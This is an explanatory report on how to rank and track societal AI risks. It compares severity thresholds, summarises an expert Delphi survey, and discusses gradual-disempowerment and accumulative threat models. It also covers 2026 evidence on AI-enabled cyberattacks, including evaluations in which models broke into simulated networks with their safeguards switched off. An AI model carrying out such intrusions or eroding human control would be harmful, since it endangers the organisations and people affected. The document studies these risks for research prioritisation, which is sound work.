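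The rule for combining dimensions also affects the rating. An older version of the UK government's *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* calculated overall impact as the mean of five scores, one of them for psychological effects, so a harm that scored 5 for psychological effects and 0 for everything else would have had an overall impact of 1. In 2026 the most severe consequences determine the score, which is much better for a risk like emotional dependence that does nearly all its damage in one dimension.

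The three standards disagree even about a simple case. The 2026 register has a new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure. Suppose an unsupervised AI agent carries out such an attack, killing 150 people and costing £300 million. The death toll would be three times SB 53's threshold, but the attack would be moderate on the UK scale and fall far short of OpenAI's threshold.

A harm can also be large enough to meet the highest threshold and still not count under the definition with the lowest. Suppose AI trading agents, all following their owners' instructions, cause a crash that costs the economy $300 billion. That loss is large enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm. But the crash would probably not count under SB 53, because the agents haven't helped to make a weapon, committed a crime or escaped anyone's control.

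A research team can set a low bar for severity, because a risk that meets it only gets studied. The team could use SB 53's harm figures as a minimum but drop the law's requirements that the harm come from a single incident and involve specific listed actions by the model. Those requirements make sense in a law that imposes duties on developers, but they would exclude most societal risks from a research list.

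### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

A threshold only sorts risks into two groups, so a team needs ratings on a common scale to rank them. The survey by Saeri and colleagues is probably the most thorough attempt to provide such ratings. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their own. The three rounds ran in September, October and November 2025. Of the 272 experts, who came from 37 countries, 214 completed all three rounds.

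The experts considered the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository over the five years to September 2030. Each rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, so the number of possible raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity according to how likely they thought each level was.

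Saeri and colleagues described each level for ten areas of harm, including these three:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Slight irregularities at most |
| 2. Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference, widespread misinformation campaigns |
| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression, weakened institutions |
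| 4. Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Breakdown of institutions, authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to $10 trillion or more | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

The other seven areas were infrastructure, property, the environment, toxic content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, and privacy. The attack on the water company is moderate on the UK scale but would be severe on this one.

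The experts rated every risk under two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue what they already do but add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce them. These five risks had the highest mean severity under business as usual:

| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual (95% interval) | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigation |
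|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

"Competitive dynamics" means companies or states racing to develop and deploy AI, and releasing unsafe systems as a result. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception and weapons design, whether people misuse them or the AI system causes harm by itself.

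Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years. With mitigation, five were still above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and power centralisation. All 24 stayed above 5%. Mean severity fell for every risk, by 0.36 to 0.53 points.

The estimated chance of catastrophe fell most for risks where it had been high, dropping by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics. The experts may have thought these risks were easier to reduce, or their estimates may have had more room to fall because they started higher. Saeri and colleagues can't tell which, and they didn't ask the experts which measures would work.

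### What the ratings can support

The figures for catastrophe are averages of expert estimates, and nobody has checked them against events. An average can also hide disagreement. The mean is 20% if every expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 20%, but also if a fifth of them put it at 80% and the rest at 5%.

Saeri and colleagues report that the experts' average severity scores clustered around "substantial", but they disagreed sharply about the chance of catastrophe. The disagreement was greater for risks with no historical record, such as misalignment (AI systems acting against human goals) and power centralisation. In their written comments on misalignment, some experts doubted that AI systems can have goals of their own, while others thought the harm could become catastrophic very quickly, a dispute that averaging their scores doesn't settle.

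The estimates are probably too high in absolute terms. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled general forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried about it. They found their results consistent with forecasting platforms "within an order of magnitude", so a 20% estimate in the survey could correspond to 2% on a platform. Participants in forecasting tournaments put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at only 0.01–0.35%, but a catastrophe was defined there as around 800 million deaths.

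The format of the questions may also have raised the estimates. People who have to divide 100 points among five boxes may put a few in every box out of caution. That would help explain why the estimated chance of catastrophe stayed above 5% even for exposure to toxic content in the scenario with mitigation.

Combining the 18 estimates into one probability would be a mistake. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues warn against this because they never asked about the joint probability, and catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The categories also overlap (the repository has two entries for weapons, for example), so the same disaster may appear in several estimates.

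The levels of the scale aren't equivalent across areas of harm either. Saeri and colleagues concede that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer to 100 million deaths than to one million. The exchange rate between lives and money varies as well. Dividing the financial bar by the number of victims gives a rough figure for each standard, taking "thousands" as 2,000 people and "hundreds of billions" as $200 billion:

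| Standard | People | Money | Dollars per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, catastrophic risk | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI, severe harm | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, severe | 100 casualties | $100 million | $1 million |
| Saeri and colleagues, catastrophic | 1 million deaths | $100 billion | $100,000 |

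At the top level of the survey's scale, the financial loss treated as equal to one death is a thousand times smaller than in OpenAI's definition. A purely economic risk can therefore be rated "catastrophic" for damage that is large but not unheard of. If the experts added up losses over the five years, $20 billion a year worldwide would be enough. Saeri and colleagues first set the catastrophic level at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The change left no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion.

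These problems make the order of the top five risks unreliable. The five mean scores differ by only 0.05 points, and the intervals for the risks' chances of catastrophe overlap. A 10% chance of catastrophe is also of little use as a minimum standard, because three-quarters of the risks meet it under business as usual. The survey gives better evidence about wide gaps, such as the one between dangerous capabilities and the risks near the bottom of the list.

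Even the wide gaps depend on how the question was asked. Overreliance and unsafe use, the subdomain that contains two of AISI's four priorities, ranked 20th by severity. But it ranked eighth when Saeri and colleagues asked all the experts to pick the three risks that concerned them most. The experts may have considered something the severity scale didn't measure, or judged risks outside their own fields by how familiar those risks were.

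### Typical harm and worst-case harm

Ranking risks by their average score favours harms that are fairly bad in most futures. Ranking them by their chance of catastrophe favours harms that usually come to little but might be disastrous. Here are two risks with invented ratings on the survey's scale, in percentage points:

| Risk | Negligible | Minor | Substantial | Severe | Catastrophic | Mean score |
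|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice scams | 0 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 0 | 3.6 |
| Market crash | 10 | 20 | 40 | 10 | 20 | 3.1 |

Scams rank first by mean score and by most likely outcome, which is severe for scams and substantial for the crash. But the crash ranks first by worst outcome, because only it can be catastrophic.

The crash also comes first by expected loss. Suppose each harm costs the minimum for its level: $10 million for substantial, $1 billion for severe and $100 billion for catastrophic. The expected loss from scams is then 0.4 × $10 million + 0.6 × $1 billion, or about $600 million. The expected loss from the crash is about $20 billion, almost all of it from the 20% chance of catastrophe. That is more than thirty times the expected loss from scams, even though the crash has the lower mean score.

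The mean score hides this because each level is roughly a hundred times as harmful as the one below, but the score rises by only one point. Moving from severe to catastrophic adds as much to the mean as moving from negligible to minor. The mean therefore describes the typical outcome and is a poor guide to expected harm.

The survey contains real cases of the same problem. Weapons and cyberattacks had the same mean severity as competitive dynamics (3.49) but a higher chance of catastrophe (21.0% versus 16.6%). Environmental harm and inequality weren't among the five risks with the highest mean severity, but both were among the five whose chance of catastrophe stayed above 10% with mitigation.

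Expected loss also has a weakness, because it can depend almost entirely on the number experts know least about. In the example, the crash ranks above scams as long as its chance of catastrophe is above about 0.5%, but few people could say with confidence whether the true figure is 0.5% or 0.05%. Ranking by worst outcome, without any probability, is even worse, because someone with enough imagination can make almost any threat model end in catastrophe.

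The team should record both the typical outcome and the worst reasonable one. If a risk ranks high on both, the choice of measure doesn't matter. If it ranks high only because of its worst outcome, the team should go back to the threat model and look for the step that turns an ordinary loss into a disaster. For the crash, that might be the failure of a clearing house, the institution that guarantees trades when one side can't pay. Researchers can study whether trading agents could cause such a failure, and the answer would be more informative than more guesses about the overall probability.

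### Harm that builds up slowly

Unlike a crash or a cyberattack, many societal risks have no date or number of victims. Suppose doctors come to rely on AI, and as a result each of 1,000 hospitals misses one more fatal illness a year. After five years, 5,000 people have died, which is enough to meet OpenAI's figure of thousands. But none of these deaths would count under SB 53, because no single incident killed more than one person.

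The UK register deliberately leaves out slow harm. It covers "acute" risks, which are distinct events that need an emergency response, and the government assesses "chronic" risks separately. In 2023 the government reclassified serious and organised crime as chronic and dropped it from the register, although it cost the UK at least £37 billion a year, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* (2023). An attack on a water company that cost less than a hundredth as much could still be included. The distinction helps emergency planners, because a slow harm such as a decline in trust doesn't call for an emergency response, but it would be an odd reason for a research body to ignore a harm.

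The government treats the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk too. In February 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether the next register would include scenarios in which people lose control of AI. The minister replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The 2026 guide keeps AI in that category but requires departments to show how chronic risks like AI worsen acute ones.

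Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that slow harm could end in human extinction or an unrecoverable decline. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two ways AI could cause either outcome. On the "decisive" hypothesis, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, typically the actions of a superintelligent system. The philosopher Toby Ord defined existential catastrophe this way and expressly excluded "any combination of events that is bad in sum". On the "accumulative" hypothesis, many smaller disruptions gradually make society less able to recover from shocks, until a triggering event causes a collapse.

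The process has three stages. AI first causes harms that are significant but local, such as disinformation, job losses, security breaches and mass surveillance. These harms then interact. People who no longer trust the news may also stop trusting election results, for example, and a government with little public trust will find it harder to respond to a financial crisis. Finally, a modest shock that a healthy society would have absorbed spreads from one weakened system to another. The early disruptions might all be rated "minor" or "substantial" if they were assessed one at a time, because the damage comes from their combination.

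In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how AI could lead to catastrophe slowly, without a final shock. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, that dependence disappears, and deliberate steering weakens too.

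The economic argument is that companies mostly make what people want because people have money from their work. Wages make up about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending about 70%. Competition would force companies to replace workers with AI, since companies that refuse would lose to competitors that automate. Most income would then no longer go to workers, who would lose influence over what the economy produces. A state that got most of its revenue from taxes on AI profits would have less reason to listen to its citizens, and companies grown rich from AI could lobby against attempts to reverse the change.

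Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people may be richer than today while their share of economic power shrinks towards zero. In the absolute case, they can't afford basic necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials. The relative case is a problem for every scale discussed so far. It can happen without anyone dying or losing money, and GDP may be growing fast, so a rating based on deaths and financial losses would be close to zero.

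The case for both scenarios rests more on argument than on measurement. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the two, points out that both assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption looks less questionable after the acceleration of 2026, but the social steps remain uncertain. Voters may demand a share of AI profits while they still have the power to get it, and states have redistributed wealth before. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power would be used to shape politics and public opinion against such measures. This is plausible, but their conclusion requires it to happen almost everywhere, and they don't show that it would.

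Limiting a severity rating to one incident works poorly for slow harm, even if a research team believes neither scenario. According to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), no single agent causes gradual loss of control and no single event defines it. Raman, Madkour and colleagues broadened *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) for a similar reason. Their first draft covered dangerous capabilities that people could misuse. After workshops with outside experts, they added harms such as large-scale discrimination and job losses, which may come from the cumulative effect of many systems in important areas of life.

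The simplest remedy is to rate the total harm over a stated period instead of the harm per incident. The missed diagnoses then count as 1,000 deaths a year. A five-year horizon like the one in the survey will still miss most of a process that takes twenty years. For slow risks, a team can give two figures, one for the harm within the planning period and one for the harm it expects later if the trend continues.

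Adding up small harms over a long enough period can make almost any nuisance look like a catastrophe, so accumulative risks need a threat model as much as sudden ones do. The model should name the disruptions, the system they weaken and the kind of shock that system could no longer survive. Kasirzadeh leaves open where the critical threshold lies, so a team that ranks an accumulative risk highly should treat finding that threshold as part of the research.

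### Who bears the harm, and how far it is reversible

Harms that get the same rating in pounds can differ greatly in how they affect people. If criminals steal £100 million from a large bank, its shareholders each lose a little, but if they steal £1,000 from each of 100,000 pensioners, many of the victims will struggle to pay for heating.

The experts in the Delphi survey thought harm would fall mostly on people with little control over AI. On a five-point scale of vulnerability, they gave AI users and "affected stakeholders", such as employees subject to an AI system's decisions, median ratings of 4 or 5 for nearly all the risks. Companies that supply computing power and data mostly got a 2. One expert pointed out that a biased system puts a bank at risk, but that a person denied a loan is far more vulnerable.

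Averages can hide harm that falls mostly on one group. Another expert gave the example of a formula doctors use to estimate kidney function. Some versions overestimate it for certain groups of patients, who are then less likely to get a transplant and more likely to die waiting for one. Those versions might still look accurate when averaged across all patients. A team will find such harm only if it reports severity separately for the groups most likely to be affected.

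The UK's method only partly accounts for who is harmed. In 2023, officials collected descriptions of how each scenario would affect vulnerable people, but kept them separate from the seven dimensions they scored. A risk that mainly hurts disabled people, for example, would not have scored higher for that reason. This separation lets readers see both the total harm and how it is distributed, and decide how much weight to give each. But people who sort the list by score may never read the descriptions.

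Reversibility is easier to overlook, because a lasting harm looks the same at first as a temporary one. Researchers can judge it by imagining that everyone stops using the AI system tomorrow and estimating what damage would remain after one year and after ten. A bank can refund the victims of a scam within weeks. A teenager who has withdrawn from friends for two years may recover, but won't get those years back. If a power company has let its experienced engineers go, switching off the AI makes things worse until the company can train new ones.

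Some of this damage can start before AI can do the work. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop learning a skill because they expect AI to replace it. If young people avoid training as radiologists for ten years and the AI then proves unreliable, hospitals will have too few radiologists for years, however quickly they withdraw the AI.

Kulveit and colleagues think gradual disempowerment would be irreversible for a deeper reason. Even the worst regimes in history needed people to work and fight for them, so the population kept some influence, and a system that failed to meet basic needs eventually collapsed. If AI did both, a regime could neglect people indefinitely. This is the most speculative part of their argument, but it explains why they consider the outcome an existential catastrophe even if it happens without violence.

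Irreversible harm deserves earlier research than reversible harm of the same size, because findings that arrive after the harm are of little use to anyone already affected. If research on a reversible harm comes too late, the victims suffer for longer, but people can still undo the damage. A slow harm that is reversible today may not be in five years, so its severity rating should include an estimate of when it will become irreversible.

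## Testing whether a risk can be tracked

An estimate of when a harm will become irreversible is only useful if somebody can see that point approaching. Trackability, the first half of AISI's feasibility test, is about whether they can. A team can assess it by asking four questions about each threat model on its list:

1. Is there an indicator, a quantity that someone can measure repeatedly and that should move with the risk?
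2. Does the indicator actually move with the risk?
3. Does it move early enough for someone to act?
4. Can the team get the data?

Most risks are related to something that can be counted, so the first question rarely rules a risk out. A team worried about emotional dependence could count downloads of companion apps. But downloads would also rise if people tried an app once and lost interest, so they might fail the second question.

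An indicator may rise when the risk hasn't, for example because a television programme about a scam prompts more victims to report it. It may also stay flat while the risk grows, because victims don't notice the harm or the people causing it hide it. Before relying on an indicator, a team should list everything that could change it other than the risk itself.

The third question is whether the warning comes early enough. Suppose an indicator starts to rise *L* months before the harm does, the figures take *R* months to reach the team, and a response takes *A* months to work. The warning is early enough if *L* − *R* ≥ *A*. If complaints about cloned voices rise six months before losses do, and the police publish the complaint figures after four months, two months are left to respond. A bank can rewrite its telephone checks in that time, but a parliament probably can't pass a law, so the answer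 depends on who is supposed to act.

Sometimes the data exist but the team can't get them. Chatbot companies hold records of what people ask their models, and banks know which customers have made fraud claims, but a research body without legal powers can only ask for this information. The team should note who holds the data and whether the holder could stop sharing them, since a company may well stop when the figures become embarrassing.

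### Three layers of evidence

A team can look for indicators at three layers: what models can do, how people use them and who is exposed, and what harm has already happened. For the invoice scam, they might look like this:

| Layer | Possible indicator | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Model capability | Tests of whether a model can imitate a known voice | Whether criminals use it, and whether companies' checks stop them |
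| Use and exposure | Share of scam calls with a cloned voice; number of companies that check payments only by phone | Use that nobody detects, and whether the attempts succeed |
| Harm done | Money that companies lose each month | Losses that nobody reports, and AI's part in the rest |

We would expect capability tests to give the earliest warning and harm figures to give the firmest evidence. AI-enabled cyberattacks are a good test of this because evidence from 2026 covers all three layers.

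### Cyberattacks: what models can do

AISI measures this capability partly with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into. In April 2026 it reported the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Its hardest range so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two OpenAI models solved it in every completed run, and an earlier one never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported the details:

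| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI ran the tests on GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before OpenAI released it, so this indicator does well on timing and access. It is less clear how closely the indicator follows the risk. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. No human defenders were watching the network, and a setup error gave the models some extra access at the start. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's warning that its earlier results don't show how models would perform against "defended enterprise systems".

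Some of the apparent change in a risk may also come from how it is measured. AISI tracks the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, measured by how long the tasks would take a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, and two later models exceeded both trends. Task length would almost triple in a year at the first rate and increase almost sixfold at the second. But AISI has also found that raising the limit on how much computing power a model may use during a test changes how fast the most capable models appear to improve. A team that compares this year's results with last year's therefore has to check that the tests set the same limit.

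Tests also become less useful as models improve. AISI took five months to design, build and secure Zero Energy, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected it to "hold for a lot longer". The success rate has reached 100%, so counting successes on the range can no longer separate a strong model from a stronger one, though measuring time and cost still can. The newer Astra model's median cost was about 60% below its predecessor's, which matters a good deal if the worry is that attackers will make many more attempts.

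### Cyberattacks: who uses them

In the UK, evidence that attackers use AI comes from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that helps organisations deal with cyberattacks. The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published on 24 November 2026, describes attackers' use of AI agents since September. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported that organisations in several sectors had suffered incidents involving "agentic offensive frameworks", software that lets AI agents carry out attacks. Security testers originally used such software to find weaknesses in their clients' systems.

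The NCSC attributed the rise to the wide availability of these frameworks, together with cheap open models and illegally resold access to commercial ones. An AI company can search its own records for signs of attacks, but it has no records of what people do with a model they have downloaded. When people use a model through a reseller, the company may see the activity without knowing who is behind it. A team that relied on AI companies' records would miss much of the use that the NCSC was worried about.

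"A marked rise" is also a judgement rather than a number, so nobody can plot it against AISI's test results or check next year whether it has doubled.

Some indicators of exposure are ambiguous. At the launch of the NCSC's annual report on 3 November, its chief executive, Richard Horne, said that developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had fixed more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that officials saw such figures as evidence that AI was transforming security. More fixes make a company safer if it installs them promptly, but until it does, each published fix may draw attackers' attention to a vulnerability the company still has. The number of fixes is therefore of little use as an indicator without data on how long companies take to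 install them.

### Cyberattacks: what harm they do

Japan has some of the best harm figures, because its Personal Information Protection Commission requires companies to report a breach within three to five days of discovery. According to *Double Trouble* (2026), the commission received fewer than 200 reports of unauthorised access a month from April to June, and then 830 in the first 16 days of October. Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) gives September's total as 303, so reports rose from about 10 a day in September to about 52 a day in early October.

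A fivefold jump in reports in a month is hard to dismiss, but attacks may not have risen fivefold. Many companies keep their customers' data with the same outside providers, so one successful attack can produce many reports. On 13 November, an attack on a single Japanese service led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies, according to *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026). If each company filed a report, that attack alone would add more reports than the 2,094 the commission had received between April and mid-October.

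A private research company, MM Research Institute, counted only 237 breach cases in Japan in all of November, so it evidently doesn't count every affected company separately. Fifty-two of the cases were at providers of online business services, a category that had stayed below 10 a month until the summer. Counting companies is better for measuring how far the harm spread, while counting separate attacks is better for measuring how active the attackers were. A team has to choose one method and use it consistently.

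The widely reported figure of 260 million people affected since April is the least useful one. It is about twice Japan's population because it counts people again each time a company loses their data. The commission's figures also exclude financial and telecommunications companies, so they can't be used to track AI-enabled attacks on banks.

In Britain, by contrast, the rate of major incidents held roughly steady from October 2025 into 2026, while AISI's tests showed capability growing fast. The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026) reported that Horne gave the NCSC's rate as four nationally significant incidents a week at the 2026 CYBERUK conference. An indicator that counts only the largest incidents may not move when attackers make many more small attacks. A steady total can also hide a change in the kinds of incident it counts. Horne said the NCSC now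 traced most of the incidents to hostile governments rather than criminals.

### How much of the rise is due to AI

The three layers support different claims about AI. In AISI's tests, the model broke into a simulated network without human help, so the break-ins are entirely attributable to AI, but they harmed nobody. At the layer of use, investigators can sometimes identify AI in a particular attack. For example, one of the frameworks the NCSC named was reportedly behind a breach at the European Commission in October. The Japanese reports record real harm, but AI's part in it is less certain. *Double Trouble* first describes many of the attacks as "powered by AI tools", then says only that many of the breaches are "thought to be" the work of attackers with such tools, and gives no count of them.

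A rise in breach reports doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. If reports go from 10 a day to 52, the extra 42 could also have come from a newly discovered flaw in popular software, a few breaches at large providers, or publicity that made companies look harder for breaches that had happened months earlier.

A better method would be to investigate a random sample. Suppose, with invented results, that specialists examine 100 of the 830 breaches and find traces of an AI framework in 40. The share for all 830 is then probably between 30% and 50%, or roughly 250 to 410 breaches. This estimate still includes some breaches that would have happened without AI. The NCSC said that none of the exploited weaknesses were new and that the tools provide nothing a typical attacker couldn't otherwise obtain. It said AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The uplift would therefore show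 mainly in the number of attempts, as it did in the invoice scam, and investigators can't see that by examining individual breaches.

So a team could defend the claims that AI-assisted attacks rose in autumn 2026 and that breaches in Japan rose steeply at about the same time. A link between the two is plausible, although the first observation is British and the second is Japanese. The team could not yet defend any figure for the share of the harm due to AI.

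### How much warning the indicators gave

In date order, the evidence looks like this:

| Date in 2026 | Layer | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April | Capability | AISI reports that a model has broken into a weakly defended simulated network |
| July | Harm | Breach reports in Japan pass 200 a month |
| September | Use | The rise in AI-assisted attacks begins, as the NCSC later reports |
| 1–16 October | Harm | Japan's commission receives 830 reports |
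| 3 November | Use | UK officials warn of a rise, but experts have not yet seen more exploitation |
| 24 November | Use | NCSC reports the rise since September |
| 1 December | Capability | AISI reports that two models have solved its hardest range |

The April test came about five months before the rise that the NCSC dates to September. That would have been enough time for a company to fix neglected security basics, but not for most governments to pass a law. The NCSC says fixing those basics would prevent nearly everything it has seen.

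Indicators of use gave less warning than one might expect. The NCSC reported the rise in exploitation more than two months after it began, and only three weeks after officials had said that experts weren't yet seeing one. By the time of the NCSC's report, the Japanese harm figures had been public for over three weeks. Reporting rules probably explain much of the difference, because harms that must be reported within days can show up in the data sooner than changes in use that analysts have to piece together from scattered incidents.

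The December result came after the attacks had risen, but it concerns a different harm. The autumn attackers exploited familiar weaknesses, much as the model did in April, while Zero Energy represents a well-defended network. AISI has estimated how long such abilities take to spread. It found that two leading open models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026, so a comparable open model might arrive between March and June 2027. This estimate is rough, because the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and may keep narrowing. Attackers who buy resold access to a closed model don't have to wait for an open one.

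### Measuring how well a society could cope

The same attack can do much more damage in one country than in another, and none of the indicators so far captures this except the time companies take to install fixes. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, proposed a way to measure the difference. They adapted methods that governments already use to assess resilience to disasters. The framework sorts indicators into three categories, here with some of their examples for cyberattacks:

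| Category | Meaning | Possible indicators |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Background conditions that make a society more likely to suffer harm | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of cyberattacks |
| Coping capacity | Resources for responding and recovering straight after a shock | Number of security professionals; how quickly organisations install fixes |
| Adaptive capacity | Policies that reduce the risk over the medium to long term | Training of future specialists; security standards for critical infrastructure |

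These indicators can change before any attack happens, so a research body could measure them even when the harm has no history. They also show where the same rise in capability would do most damage. If two countries face the same number of attacks and AI doubles that number, but 1% succeed in one country and 5% in the other, the second will suffer five times as many extra breaches. Gandhi and colleagues suggest that developers could use the results to decide which risks to prioritize and how strict their safeguards should be.

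A trial of the framework on Australia, using public data, pointed to some practical gaps, such as weak stockpiles for health emergencies and too few government bodies meeting core requirements for cyber staff. But the trial had no baseline for how much resilience would be enough, so it couldn't show whether Australia was adequately prepared. Many of the sources were international rankings, and a country can climb a ranking because others got worse, which doesn't make it better protected against an attacker. Up-to-date data were often hard to find, and the trial turned up no cybersecurity index that published useful figures for its component parts.

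The framework has some problems as a tracking method. It describes a single point in time, so it can show that a country is ill-prepared but not that an attack is coming. Some of its proxies are loose. For example, it uses the number of accounts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a proxy for the number of security professionals, but the number of accounts would also rise if more students took up programming. It also uses the number of past attacks as a measure of vulnerability, so a team that combined this measure with a separate count of harm would count the same attacks twice.

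For now, such indicators seem most useful for helping to interpret the three layers. For example, a jump in capability is more urgent if most companies take two months to install a fix than if they take two days.

### Incident databases

For many harms, no regulator collects reports, so a team has to rely on databases that volunteers or researchers compile from news stories and submissions. The number of entries depends on how many incidents happened and what share of them somebody recorded. If 1,000 people a year suffer some harm and a database records 5% of the cases, it gains 50 entries a year. If more press coverage raises the share to 15%, it gains 150, and the harm appears to have tripled.

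The bias also affects which harms look common. Well-recorded incidents tend to be sudden and visible, with a victim who knows that AI was involved. A deepfake of a politician is likely to be recorded within hours, but a person who is turned down for a job because an AI system misread their application may never find out, and so never report it.

A legal duty to report breaches, like Japan's, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because companies can report only the breaches they discover. If an attacker copies data without leaving a trace, the breach doesn't appear in the commission's figures.

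Researchers can sometimes use two databases to estimate how many incidents are missing from both, with a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 30% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the total is about 500, of which 210 are in neither database. This estimate assumes that an incident's presence in one database doesn't affect its chance of being in the other. If both databases rely on newspapers, they will overlap more than independent databases would, and the true total will be higher than 500.

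Incident databases are better for finding out how a harm happens than how often. One well-documented case can show that a step in a threat model is real. Measuring a trend requires a stable reporting rule, and few AI incident databases are likely to have one. Gandhi and colleagues list incident monitoring among the things their framework still needs, along with long-term studies of how people use AI.

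### The bias towards familiar harms

The main objection to a trackability test is that it favours harms that people already know how to measure. Banks have counted fraud for decades, so fraud passes easily. Nobody publishes a monthly figure for how much doctors' ability to diagnose without AI has declined, so that risk may fail the test even if it would do as much damage as fraud. A team that applies the test strictly will keep choosing familiar harms, and the data it adds will make those harms even easier to choose in future.

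Gandhi and colleagues' own framework illustrates the problem. They chose cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks for their first version because a major international report had highlighted them and companies' safety frameworks already had thresholds for them. They considered loss of control over AI but left it out because the definitions needed to assess a society's capacity were underdeveloped. That was reasonable for a prototype, but a comparison of countries based on it would omit a risk that many researchers consider the most serious.

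The test may also give lower priority to harms that somebody is trying to hide. A state that quietly enters a power company's network and waits is harder to track than a gang that makes thousands of clumsy attempts, but it may be more dangerous. Harm to people with little money or influence is often poorly recorded, so a test based on existing data is unfair as well as incomplete. Gandhi and colleagues think the affected communities should have a say in which risks such a framework covers, because the choice will depend on somebody's values in any case.

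The best reply is that research can create the missing indicator, as AISI did when it built Zero Energy. AISI also analysed 177,000 tools made for AI agents to learn what tasks the agents perform, because there had been little systematic evidence on this. Surveys of emotional reliance are similar. Japan's commission released preliminary breach statistics for the first time in autumn 2026.

This reply works only for some risks, so a team should separate "not tracked yet" from "cannot be tracked in time". A risk is not tracked yet if the team can name an indicator, say what it would take to produce it, and expect the first useful figures while someone can still act on them. Here is how three risks might look to a team with a two-year planning period:

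| Risk | What it would take to track it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI agents destabilise a stock market | The exchange makes traders label orders placed by agents; first figures in a year | Not tracked yet |
| Doctors lose diagnostic skill | Researchers test the same doctors without AI each year; first trend in two years | Not tracked yet, but only just |
| A small group plans a single AI-assisted attack in secret | Someone would have to detect the group before it acts | Cannot be tracked in time by use or harm |

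The doctors' case is time-sensitive because in a few years there may be no hospitals without AI left for comparison. If the team puts off the study because no data exist yet, it may lose the chance to track the risk.

The secret attack shows why a team should check all three layers before giving up on a risk. The attack has no series of earlier harms to follow, and the group hides its use of AI, but tests can still show whether models could help with such an attack. Those tests give some warning about the danger in general, though none about this group. A risk that fails at every layer may still deserve work on prevention, which doesn't require knowing when an attack will happen. It shouldn't get a monitoring programme, because the figures would look reassuring until the attack happened.

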